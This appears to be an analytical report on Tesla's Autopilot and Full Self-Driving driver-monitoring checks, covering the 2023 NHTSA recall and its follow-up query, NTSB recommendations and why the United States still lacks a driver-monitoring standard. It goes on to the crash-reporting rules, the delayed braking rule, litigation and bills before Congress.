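While NHTSA was asking about the hidden setting, it was finishing a much larger investigation. That investigation had begun on 13 August 2021 with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. On 8 June 2022, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. Between 16 October and 4 December 2023, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions, its expectation that Tesla would issue a voluntary recall, and the software changes Tesla was offering.

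Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed on 12 December, covers 2,031,220 cars. They include Model S cars from as early as 2012 and all Model X, Model 3 and Model Y cars with Autosteer built up to 7 December 2023. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, which was in every earlier version of the Autosteer software.

According to Tesla's description of the defect, the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Tesla said a crash was more likely if drivers did not stay responsible for the car and ready to intervene, did not notice that Autosteer was off, or did not realize that they were using it in conditions it handled poorly.

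Tesla wrote that it was issuing the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" and "in the interest of resolving" NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA later stated that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall filing. Tesla's description of the defect is close to the agency's view, but it is poor evidence of what Tesla believed, because a company has to describe a defect in order to file a recall.

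The remedy was a free software update, version 2023.44.30, which cars with a cabin camera and one of Tesla's two newest Autopilot computers began to receive on or shortly after 12 December. Older cars and those without a camera had to wait. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* told owners that neither the recall nor the remedy would disable Autosteer, and that they could install the update at their convenience. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla the following May, divides the remedy into five parts and raises doubts about two of them.

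| Problem | What Tesla changed | NHTSA's later concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting in which overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold, and drivers can change it, even while driving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls | None specific to this change |
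| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch Autopilot on | More monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered the sensitivity and the sampling period |
| Drivers stop supervising | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether the car has a usable camera | None specific to this change |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in Model 3 and Model Y only | None specific to this change |

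The suspension is the largest change for a driver who persistently ignores the reminders. From 2016, such a driver lost Autopilot until the next drive. After the recall, a driver with repeated lapses could lose it for a week. The recall changed much less for a driver who answered each reminder promptly, as Brown had for most of his last trip.

### Why NHTSA judged the old checks too weak

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and published its reasons that day in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where grip was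 poor. In the other 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and the car then drifted out of its lane.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, that was at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

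NHTSA added that these drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". The problem resembled the one in Brown's crash but now affected many cars. Drivers could satisfy the check and still fail to respond to something in plain view. Most of these drivers had not been ignoring alarms, which makes the check much harder to defend.

Crash data can't show how often the check succeeded, because a driver who sees a hazard and brakes in time usually doesn't appear in it. For the same reason, the data will always include many inattentive drivers. NHTSA acknowledged that nobody knew the true rate of crashes with Autopilot on, partly because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes to the company when an airbag or similar device has fired. The agency therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash and on a comparison with other makers' systems.

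That comparison led NHTSA to call Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot combined a weak check on the driver with steering that worked in many conditions and was easy to switch on. It also resisted manual steering. When the driver steered, Autosteer switched off and stayed off, while cruise control kept the car moving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed it.

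This design may have interacted badly with the steering-torque check, although NHTSA doesn't make the connection. Drivers had to push on the wheel hard enough to satisfy the check, but not so hard that they cancelled Autosteer. Of the 55 accidental-override crashes investigators examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's push cancelled Autosteer. The agency doesn't report how many of those drivers were responding to a reminder.

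### Did the remedy work?

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that the agency was concerned about crashes in repaired cars and the results of its own first tests of the remedy. The query, RQ24009, covers Autopilot, and NHTSA's letter to Tesla expressly excludes Full Self-Driving.

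NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine frontal, six on slippery roads and five after accidental overrides. The remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address, but that doesn't mean it failed. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA had classified 216 crashes under the same three headings, about 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month in the little over four months after the remedy. The drop might reflect a real improvement, but it might equally reflect the gradual rollout, late reports, or drivers moving from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving. Researchers would need the number of miles driven with and without the remedy to tell, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures week by week.

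At its research centre, NHTSA compared cars before and after the remedy, with the cabin camera covered in the remedied condition. Its testers were "unable to identify a difference" in when the sequence of warnings began. This suggests that any earlier warnings depended on the camera, which is a particular concern for the older cars in the recall that don't have one. The test was preliminary and measured only when the warnings began. It didn't assess the larger text, the one-week suspension, or how the remedy performs when the camera has a clear view.

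NHTSA also worried that the remedy might not last. Within five months of the recall, Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. The agency doesn't state whether the change made the check stricter or more lenient, and Tesla may have been correcting false alarms. But if a carmaker can change a recall remedy through another download, the regulator has to keep tracking the software long after owners have installed the fix.

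Tesla had also released two other updates, one to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning and one for high-speed crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall. It asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall, since a fix for a safety defect normally belongs in one, which the agency supervises.

Tesla's answers are not public. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), the company requested confidential treatment on 1 July 2024 for its entire first response. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), dated 27 August, gave Tesla more time for some of the remaining answers. The query appears to be still open, with no public sign that NHTSA has reached a conclusion.

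Nearly all the recalled cars now have the updated software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as repaired as of January 2026, or 98.8 percent of those recalled. Few recalls that require a workshop visit get close to that rate. The figure doesn't measure whether the software has made drivers more attentive.

### From the wheel to the eyes

Until mid-2024, drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving had to apply force to the wheel regularly as well as pass the camera's checks. Version 12.4 relied mainly on the camera, with wheel reminders only when the camera could not see the driver's eyes well enough. Musk had presented the end of the wheel reminder as an improvement for customers.

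This change means that drivers who watch the road with both hands in their lap get fewer interruptions than before, while those who rest a hand on the wheel and read the centre screen should get more. It also addressed a well-founded complaint that drivers got reminders when they were already holding the wheel. The NTSB had been asking since 2017 for a better check than steering-wheel torque.

But Tesla's manuals still required FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive at all times, as Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, noted in an email to Tesla in August or September 2025. A driver could now keep their hands off the wheel for a whole journey without getting a reminder.

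The email was mainly about Tesla's plan for a new message suggesting Full Self-Driving to drivers whom the car judged to be drowsy. Topka objected that this recommended the system when a driver might be least able to supervise it. She also cited two public statements that Tesla or its representatives had made that August. One promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention", and the other described a trend towards fewer "nags". She asked Tesla to reconcile these statements with its manuals by 30 September.

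At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, Musk said the company was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove, and that it might allow this within a month or two. In December, when a user on X asked whether the latest software version allowed texting, he replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and those bans still apply when a Level 2 system is on.

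If the software behaves as Musk described, the car allows longer glances away when it classifies the traffic as easy. Varying the threshold with the risk makes some sense, but Musk was offering later reminders in easy places when the NTSB wanted earlier ones in difficult places. Easy conditions can also be dangerous, since the Ford driver in San Antonio hit a stationary car on a quiet, open road.

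### Sleeping drivers and older drivers in 2026

The drowsiness message reached customers with software version 2025.32.3. It read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to a WIRED report quoted in the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026). Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary in September 2026 after NBC News found 43 videos, 17 of them posted that year, of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. NBC also described drivers using laptops and watching videos with Full Self-Driving on, and some told its reporters they had evaded the camera monitoring.

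Popa (2026) also reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that NBC found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." UNECE's drafters had expected that kind of change in drivers as systems improved.

Forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because millions of Teslas are on American roads, people post what will attract attention, and some of the drivers may have been pretending. The videos do suggest that the check has sometimes failed at its most basic task, since a sleeping driver can't supervise the car. Data on how often the cars detect closed eyes and what happens next would be more useful, and Tesla is in the best position to provide it.

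Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA whether it had seen the videos, what it had learned from Tesla and how many crashes involving drowsy or disengaged drivers it had identified since January 2024. He also asked how well it thought the camera worked, including when its view of the driver is poor, and what evidence would lead the agency to seek another recall. The letter set a deadline of 30 September. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla, the Department of Transportation and NHTSA did not immediately comment.

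NHTSA was already investigating Full Self-Driving on other grounds. One inquiry, covering 3.2 million cars, concerns whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, says that drivers in nine crashes may not have known that the system was performing poorly or that they were responsible for intervening. Even an attentive driver needs that information, because a driver who can see a little through the fog may assume that the car can detect more.

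Tesla has been promoting Full Self-Driving to people who may find supervision harder than most. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a video that the company posted in July of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses the system to run errands and visit her family. In March, Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman in a Cybertruck and wrote that the system "can give you back your freedom". Musk has said that it "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". On its support pages, Tesla still requires drivers to stay attentive and monitor the road.

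Osmonbekov quotes two personal injury lawyers who object that the people with most to gain from such a system are often the least able to supervise it. Lawyers who sue over car crashes are not neutral, but their point is strong, because slower reactions and poorer eyesight make someone worse at both driving and supervising. Tesla could reply that many of these people would drive anyway, and that an 87-year-old with Full Self-Driving may be safer than the same person without it. That is possible, but showing it would require crash data broken down by age. A gaze monitor doesn't help much, because it can confirm that a driver is looking at the road but not that they could react in time.

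### Tesla's case for fewer reminders

Tesla's argument has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that the camera measures attention better than the wheel does, so the wheel reminders are redundant. This is largely right as a criticism of the wheel check. It justifies replacing that check with a camera check that is at least as demanding, but it doesn't justify letting drivers look away from the road for longer.

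The other part is that the software has become so good that drivers need to watch it less. EV inFocus's *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, an article on the 2023 recall, quotes Tesla as arguing that its customers are "far safer" when they can choose when to use Autopilot. Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, against one per 1.4 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it. More recently, Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited statistics that they say prove Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla was exaggerating.

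The 2022 comparison favours Autopilot by a factor of about 3.5, but people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer with or without it, and they take over when conditions get difficult. The comparison also tends to count only severe crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla's published rates typically depend on whether airbags or similar devices fire, and that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. This matters less than the difference in roads, because Tesla applied the same measure to both groups.

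A more basic problem with using such figures to justify fewer reminders is that they describe cars with a human supervisor, who had to satisfy whatever check was in force at the time. A low crash rate may mean that the software rarely errs, that drivers catch most of its errors, or both. If drivers catch many errors, a weaker check could raise the crash rate that Tesla cites to justify the change.

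Suppose a hypothetical system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its drivers catch 99 percent of them, so one error gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one error every 10,000 miles but drivers relax and catch only 90 percent, one error still gets through every 100,000 miles. The better software has made driving more comfortable without reducing the number of uncaught errors. If drivers had kept catching 99 percent, only one error would have gotten through every million miles.

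Tesla could still be right to relax the reminders. If errors become rare enough, a system may be safer unsupervised than an attentive human driver, and reminders would then serve little purpose. But such a car would not need a supervising driver, and Tesla still tells customers that its cars do. To support relaxing reminders while still requiring supervision, the company could publish how often drivers have to intervene, how quickly they do so, and whether either changed when it relaxed the reminders. Its cars record much of the data needed.

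### The changes in order

| Date | What changed for the driver | Who acted, and what came before | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Autosteer arrives with a wheel check; touching the wheel clears the warnings | Tesla, at launch | Starting point |
| September 2016 | New reminder timing; lockout for the rest of the drive | Tesla, after the Williston crash and during an NHTSA investigation | Tighter |
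| June 2018 | More frequent wheel reminders | Tesla, after the Mountain View crash | Tighter |
| May 2021 | Cabin camera adds alerts for inattention in Model 3 and Model Y | Tesla, after the crash in Spring, Texas | Tighter |
| By mid-2023 | A hidden setting removes wheel reminders | Tesla, after Musk's promise; NHTSA then ordered an explanation | Looser, in an unknown number of cars |
| December 2023 | Larger alerts, extra checks and one-week suspensions | Tesla, after an NHTSA investigation whose analysis it disputed | Tighter, by an uncertain amount |
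| By May 2024 | Altered sensitivity of the monitoring after activation | Tesla, after the recall | Unknown |
| Mid-2024 | Gaze largely replaces wheel reminders in Full Self-Driving | Tesla, citing convenience | Looser for hands, stricter for eyes |
| December 2025 | Texting permitted in some traffic, according to Musk | Musk, after months of promising fewer reminders | Looser, if the software matches his description |

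## Why does the United States still have no driver-monitoring standard?

When NHTSA judged Tesla's steering-torque check inadequate, it had no driver-monitoring standard to measure the check against. The NTSB has asked for better checks since 2017 and for a standard since 2020, but NHTSA has never proposed one. The public record contains good evidence about some of the reasons for that delay, but much less about what carmakers wanted.

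### Nine years of recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB first asked carmakers to act, recommending that six whose Level 2 systems relied on steering torque alone find a more effective way to tell whether a driver was engaged. That recommendation, H-17-42, is still open. The NTSB rates five makers' responses as acceptable and the sixth's as unacceptable, but does not name the sixth in its 2026 report. In 2020, it complained publicly that Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied.

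The driver in the 2018 Mountain View crash had been playing a game on his phone. In response to the crash, the NTSB in 2020 asked NHTSA (H-20-3) and SAE International (H-20-7) to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. It also asked NHTSA to require monitoring that met those standards in all new Level 2 cars (H-20-4). One weakness was that the requirement could come only after the standards, which depended partly on SAE, a private body with no duty to take part.

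NHTSA replied in June 2020 that it was researching driver monitoring and had liaisons on two SAE committees studying the subject. The NTSB rated this acceptable in 2021. When it closed both recommendations to NHTSA in March 2026, it again recorded "acceptable action", although NHTSA had neither written a standard nor required one. The NTSB was giving credit for continuing research, so its ratings are a poor guide to whether any car has changed.

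| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Status after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | A better check than steering torque | Open; five responses acceptable, one unacceptable |
| H-17-37, H-17-39, H-17-40 | Department of Transportation and NHTSA | Define, record and report data on automated systems | Closed as unacceptable; replaced by H-26-3 |
| H-20-3, H-20-4 | NHTSA | Develop a monitoring standard, then require it | Closed as acceptable; replaced by H-26-4 |
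| H-20-7 | SAE International | Help to develop the standard | Closed as unacceptable; no response |
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Guidelines for the design of Level 2 systems | New |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Cars that notify their makers of reportable crashes | New |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Recorders that capture Level 2 data | New, but already rated unacceptable |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Capable driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars | New, awaiting a response |

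In recommendation H-26-4, the NTSB drops the intermediate step and asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring with at least three functions. The system must warn drivers when short glances away add up over a prolonged period, which Ford's software did not do in San Antonio. It must distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, as in Philadelphia. It must also use more than one kind of signal and time its first and later warnings to minimize how long the driver looks away from the road.

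None of these functions has a numerical limit. A "prolonged period" could be thirty seconds or several minutes, and engineers could disagree about which warning interval minimizes the time a driver looks away. NHTSA would have to choose the limits, and it could start from Euro NCAP's three-second and ten-seconds-in-thirty rules.

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days, or by mid-July. In late June, Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that NHTSA had not yet responded.

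### What stood in the way

At a meeting on 31 July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that there were no standards partly because SAE had shown a lack of interest in helping to develop them. SAE did not respond to the NTSB, so its reasons are unknown. Many members of SAE's committees work for carmakers and suppliers, and their employers may not have wanted a standard. The members may also have thought the science was too immature. But SAE's reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because NHTSA said at the same meeting that it had enough expertise to develop the standards on its own.

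Federal policy has also concentrated on more highly automated cars. The Department of Transportation has published four versions of its automated-vehicle policy since 2016, and all of them cover only Levels 3 to 5. Officials can regard a Level 2 car as an ordinary car with extra features because it still has a human driver, but excluding Level 2 leaves out the systems that people actually own. Michael Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, urged a House subcommittee in January to bring Level 2 into federal automated-vehicle programmes. He said that Level 2 cars had been implicated in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. Level 2 cars are also much more common, so this comparison doesn't show which kind is more dangerous per mile.

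NHTSA still prioritizes driverless cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finalize requirements for self-driving cars' behavior before President Trump's term ends. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) contrasts this approach with that of the European Union, which now requires new cars to have a camera that watches the driver.

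Congress had a chance to order a standard in 2021. Carrier Management (2021), an insurance trade publication, reported in April that Senators Ed Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Amy Klobuchar were introducing a bill that would require NHTSA to mandate driver monitoring and to study how it could prevent distraction, complacency and foreseeable misuse. The senators hoped to attach the bill to that year's infrastructure legislation. Section 24209 of the infrastructure law, which Congress passed in November, directed NHTSA to do the research but didn't order it outright to issue a rule.

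The research has been slow to appear. In late 2025, Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter to NHTSA noting that the agency had made none of it public. NHTSA presented some initial results at a meeting that November, four years after the law passed.

Part of the difficulty is technical. Federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms", and courts enforce this requirement strictly, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. For driver monitoring, NHTSA would have to specify where a test driver looks, for how long, in what light, and what counts as a warning. Two laboratories testing the same car would need to reach the same result, even though test drivers differ in height, eye shape and whether they wear glasses. A carmaker that failed an ambiguous test could challenge it in court.

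Euro NCAP and IIHS face the same measurement problem but already test these systems. IIHS checks how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects a driver holding a rectangular object that stands in for a phone. Rating organizations can tolerate more error than a regulator because a disputed score doesn't keep a car off the market, but their tests suggest that the problem can be solved. Technical difficulty is therefore a better explanation for a slow rule than for six years without a proposal.

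A statutory deadline might not have helped much. The same infrastructure law gave the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to require all new passenger cars to have technology that detects or prevents impaired driving. NHTSA asked for early comments in January 2024, through an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, and received more than 18,000, but it missed the deadline. In its spring 2025 agenda, it planned to finish analysing the comments by November 2026 and gave no date for a proposed or final rule.

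That rule matters for driver monitoring because a camera pointed at the driver can also be used to check for signs of impairment. The NTSB had recommended either alcohol sensors or advanced driver monitoring, and it urged NHTSA to deploy available technology immediately rather than pursue standards that might be unachievable. NHTSA evidently struggles to write rules for new driver-monitoring technology, even when Congress has told it to.

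Since early 2025, an executive order has also required agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation. This may discourage NHTSA from proposing a driver-monitoring standard, but it doesn't rule one out. On 3 June 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules removing obsolete text and designated all of them as deregulatory actions. The order also cannot explain why administrations of both parties set no standard for Level 2 monitoring before 2025.

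### What carmakers asked for

Commercial pressure is harder to trace. When NHTSA proposes a rule, companies file comments and petitions that anyone can read. It has never proposed a rule on driver monitoring, so there is no such record. Private lobbying may have helped prevent a proposal, but the absence of one doesn't show that it did.

The industry's public position in 2021 was that carmakers should act voluntarily. In the same month that the three senators announced their bill, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group for carmakers, published principles for cars with Level 2 systems. It said that driver monitoring should be standard equipment in these cars and that carmakers should consider using cameras. Tesla was not a member. Carmakers may have believed in these principles and also hoped they would make a federal rule seem unnecessary.

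Seat-belt reminders are a better-documented comparison because they also use annoyance to make people behave safely. In early 2025, NHTSA finalized a rule that would expand front-seat warnings from September 2026 and require rear-seat warnings from September 2027. Industry petitioners asked for more time, arguing that the short lead time might lead automakers to delay or cancel vehicle models. In April 2026, NHTSA moved both dates to September 2028, according to Inside Global Tech. The agency accepted that the original dates could disrupt the market, but it denied most of the petitioners' other requests.

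In that case, concerns about speed to market clearly delayed a safety reminder. This shows that NHTSA takes such concerns into account, but not that they are why it has not set a driver-monitoring standard.

### Related duties that have loosened

NHTSA has relaxed or postponed several requirements that affect Level 2 cars. Since July 2021, its Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. According to the NTSB, these are crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or require a vehicle to be towed.

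Makers originally had one day after learning of a crash to report it if it involved a death, a hospital trip or a vulnerable road user, and five days to report the rest. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA extended the limit to five days for all these crashes. In April, the Department of Transportation had said it wanted to remove unnecessary and duplicative reporting. Inside Global Tech calls the changes modest and says they generally reduced the burden on companies while preserving the data NHTSA considers critical.

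Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team had recommended going much further and abolishing crash reporting, a requirement that Tesla opposed. This is direct evidence of commercial pressure from Tesla, but NHTSA kept the order. A four-day delay in reporting makes it harder to investigate a crash while the evidence is fresh, though it conceals much less than abolition would have.

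The dropped rule on data recorders may matter more. Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two samples a second to ten. But carmakers still don't have to record whether a Level 2 system was on, what warnings it gave, or whether it detected a hazard.

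In its autumn 2024 agenda, NHTSA planned to seek comments on adding such data, but it dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB does not say why. It called the inaction "alarming" and pointed out that Europe already requires recorders to capture the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems. A monitoring standard would be harder to enforce without this information, because investigators could not reliably tell whether a car had warned its driver.

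The third change concerns protection when the driver fails to react. A 2024 NHTSA standard requires new cars to brake automatically and avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must still activate automatically, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The requirements also apply at night.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give major carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years later than planned. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, Morrison says that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The agency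 is also asking for data on false alarms and the danger of unexpected braking.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" and found it puzzling that the same department was trying to speed up driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The comparison is imperfect, because driverless cars often carry more sensors than ordinary ones. NHTSA's technical reason is plausible and fits Ford's statement to the NTSB that stationary cars are hard to recognize at night. Carmakers had also fought the rule. In November 2024, NHTSA denied a petition to reconsider it, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued two months later. The proposed delay therefore serves the industry's interests, but test results also support it.

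The NTSB estimated that if the car in the San Antonio crash had begun braking hard 146 feet from the Honda, it would have hit it at about 39 mph instead of 74. That would have cut the likelihood of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent, according to research the agency cites. But a car could brake later or less hard at that speed and still comply with the standard, so the benefit is uncertain. Under the proposal, makers could sell new Level 2 cars for two more model years with neither a monitoring standard nor this braking backup.

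### Why Tesla files most of the crash reports

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total. No other maker reported more than 99, and nine reported fewer than ten. These counts mostly reflect how companies learn about crashes, so they are a poor basis for ranking makers by safety.

The reporting order applies only once a maker learns of a crash, so a company with a good detection system has to file more reports and looks more dangerous. Tesla's cars automatically send the company crash data, which were the source for 83 percent of its reports. Many other makers depend on owners, insurers and complaints to learn of crashes, and Ford's data programmes don't transmit whether the airbags fired. The NTSB has proposed requiring cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes, which would largely remove the advantage of makers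 that detect fewer crashes.

The NTSB's percentages give a rough estimate of how much of Tesla's larger number of reports is due to automatic reporting. If Tesla's 2,439 reports are 85 percent of the total, all the other makers together filed about 430. Without its automatic reports, Tesla would still have about 415, nearly as many as the others filed from every source. Yet the others sell far more cars in the United States than Tesla does. Nine large makers account for most of the market, and 54 percent of their 2023 models had the lane centring that makes Level 2 driving possible.

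So automatic reporting accounts for most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Tesla owners may drive more miles with their systems on, journalists and police may be more likely to notice a crash involving a Tesla, or Tesla's system may crash more often. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many miles people drive with each system on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make companies report those miles, and NHTSA has not done so.

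In 2024, six senators pressed NHTSA on partial automation, warning that drivers were using these systems on roads the systems weren't designed for, and that the technology could encourage complacency and overconfidence even on suitable roads. Streetsblog USA's *Progressive Senators Say Its Time for the Feds to Regulate Vehicle Automation* (2024) includes the criticism that NHTSA has made these risks harder to reduce by not requiring complete crash data. Incomplete data also makes a monitoring rule harder to justify, because the agency can't easily estimate how many crashes the rule would prevent.

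### Ratings instead of rules

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that American carmakers "are left to create and test to their own standards". She complained that a car can earn five stars in the government's ratings without any technology to prevent collisions. She also said that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because she knows she will get distracted.

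Homendy credited IIHS and Consumer Reports with filling the regulatory gap. IIHS published its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. It rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal, one (from Lexus) acceptable, and none good. The grades depended on the camera or wheel sensor and on other factors, including how warnings escalate, what the car does when a driver doesn't respond, and whether the system works with the seat belt unfastened.

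Consumer Reports began rating Level 2 systems in 2023 and ranked Ford's BlueCruise first that year. IIHS rated BlueCruise poor, so it is somewhat surprising that the NTSB counts both ratings as favourable. The disagreement is understandable, since IIHS graded only the safeguards, while Consumer Reports also gives credit for how well a system drives and how easy it is to use. But it makes the ratings a weaker substitute for a standard, because a maker can advertise whichever score it prefers, and a buyer who sees a first-place ranking may never hear about the other rating.

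When IIHS published its results, its president said that fixes were readily available, because each category had at least one system that performed well, and that some might need only a software update. Makers should therefore have been able to respond cheaply, but there is little evidence that they did. They seldom explain why they change a threshold, and the NTSB still found substantial differences between their systems in 2026.

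More makers now use cameras to watch the driver, but that trend began before the IIHS ratings. Europe's rules and Euro NCAP's ratings give makers another reason to use cameras, because they prefer to build the same equipment for several markets. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation may also have contributed. The NTSB rated five makers' responses acceptable, but that doesn't establish that they would have kept the wheel check without the recommendation.

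### A verdict in Florida and a sales threat in California

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S on Autopilot had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault and Tesla one-third, and $200 million of the award was punitive damages. Tesla, which has appealed, argued that the driver alone was responsible because he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the cruise control.

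The sum is large enough to matter to a carmaker, but the verdict is poorly suited to improving driver monitoring. It came more than six years after the crash and concerned software that Tesla had since changed several times. The jury didn't have to decide how long a driver may look away or what a camera should detect, so the verdict sets no limit for engineers to meet. Tesla also doesn't seem to have become more cautious afterwards. Four months later, Musk told an owner that the latest software allowed texting in some traffic.

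Settlements give even less guidance, because they usually end a case before a court has ruled on the design. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state for 30 days unless the company corrected its claims. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend sales.

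Tesla responded within about two months to a threat to its sales in one of its most important markets. Commercial incentives can evidently strengthen a safeguard when the penalty is immediate and the company knows exactly how to avoid it. However, Tesla changed only its wording. Clearer names may reduce the number of owners who think the car can drive itself, but they don't change when the car warns a driver who looks away.

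### Proposals up to December 2026

Several bills before Congress deal with automated driving, but driver monitoring is not their main subject. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would create a federal framework for self-driving vehicles. Sidley notes that versions in 2017 and 2021 failed to become law. Inside Global Tech describes a second bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which would reform NHTSA's car ratings and have the agency help educate consumers about automation. Education may help new owners, but the drivers in the NTSB's Level 2 investigations had come to rely on their systems too much even though, as far as the agency could tell, they knew what the systems could do.

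Markey and Blumenthal have continued to press for tighter rules. On 17 December 2025, they introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3536* (2025), which Senator Markey's office describes as a ban on operating self-driving technology outside the conditions it was designed for. Such a limit would reduce the demands on drivers, much as Ford's restriction of hands-free driving to mapped highways does, but it would not require cars to check whether drivers were watching. Markey has also introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would strengthen crash reporting for both driverless cars and driver assistance.

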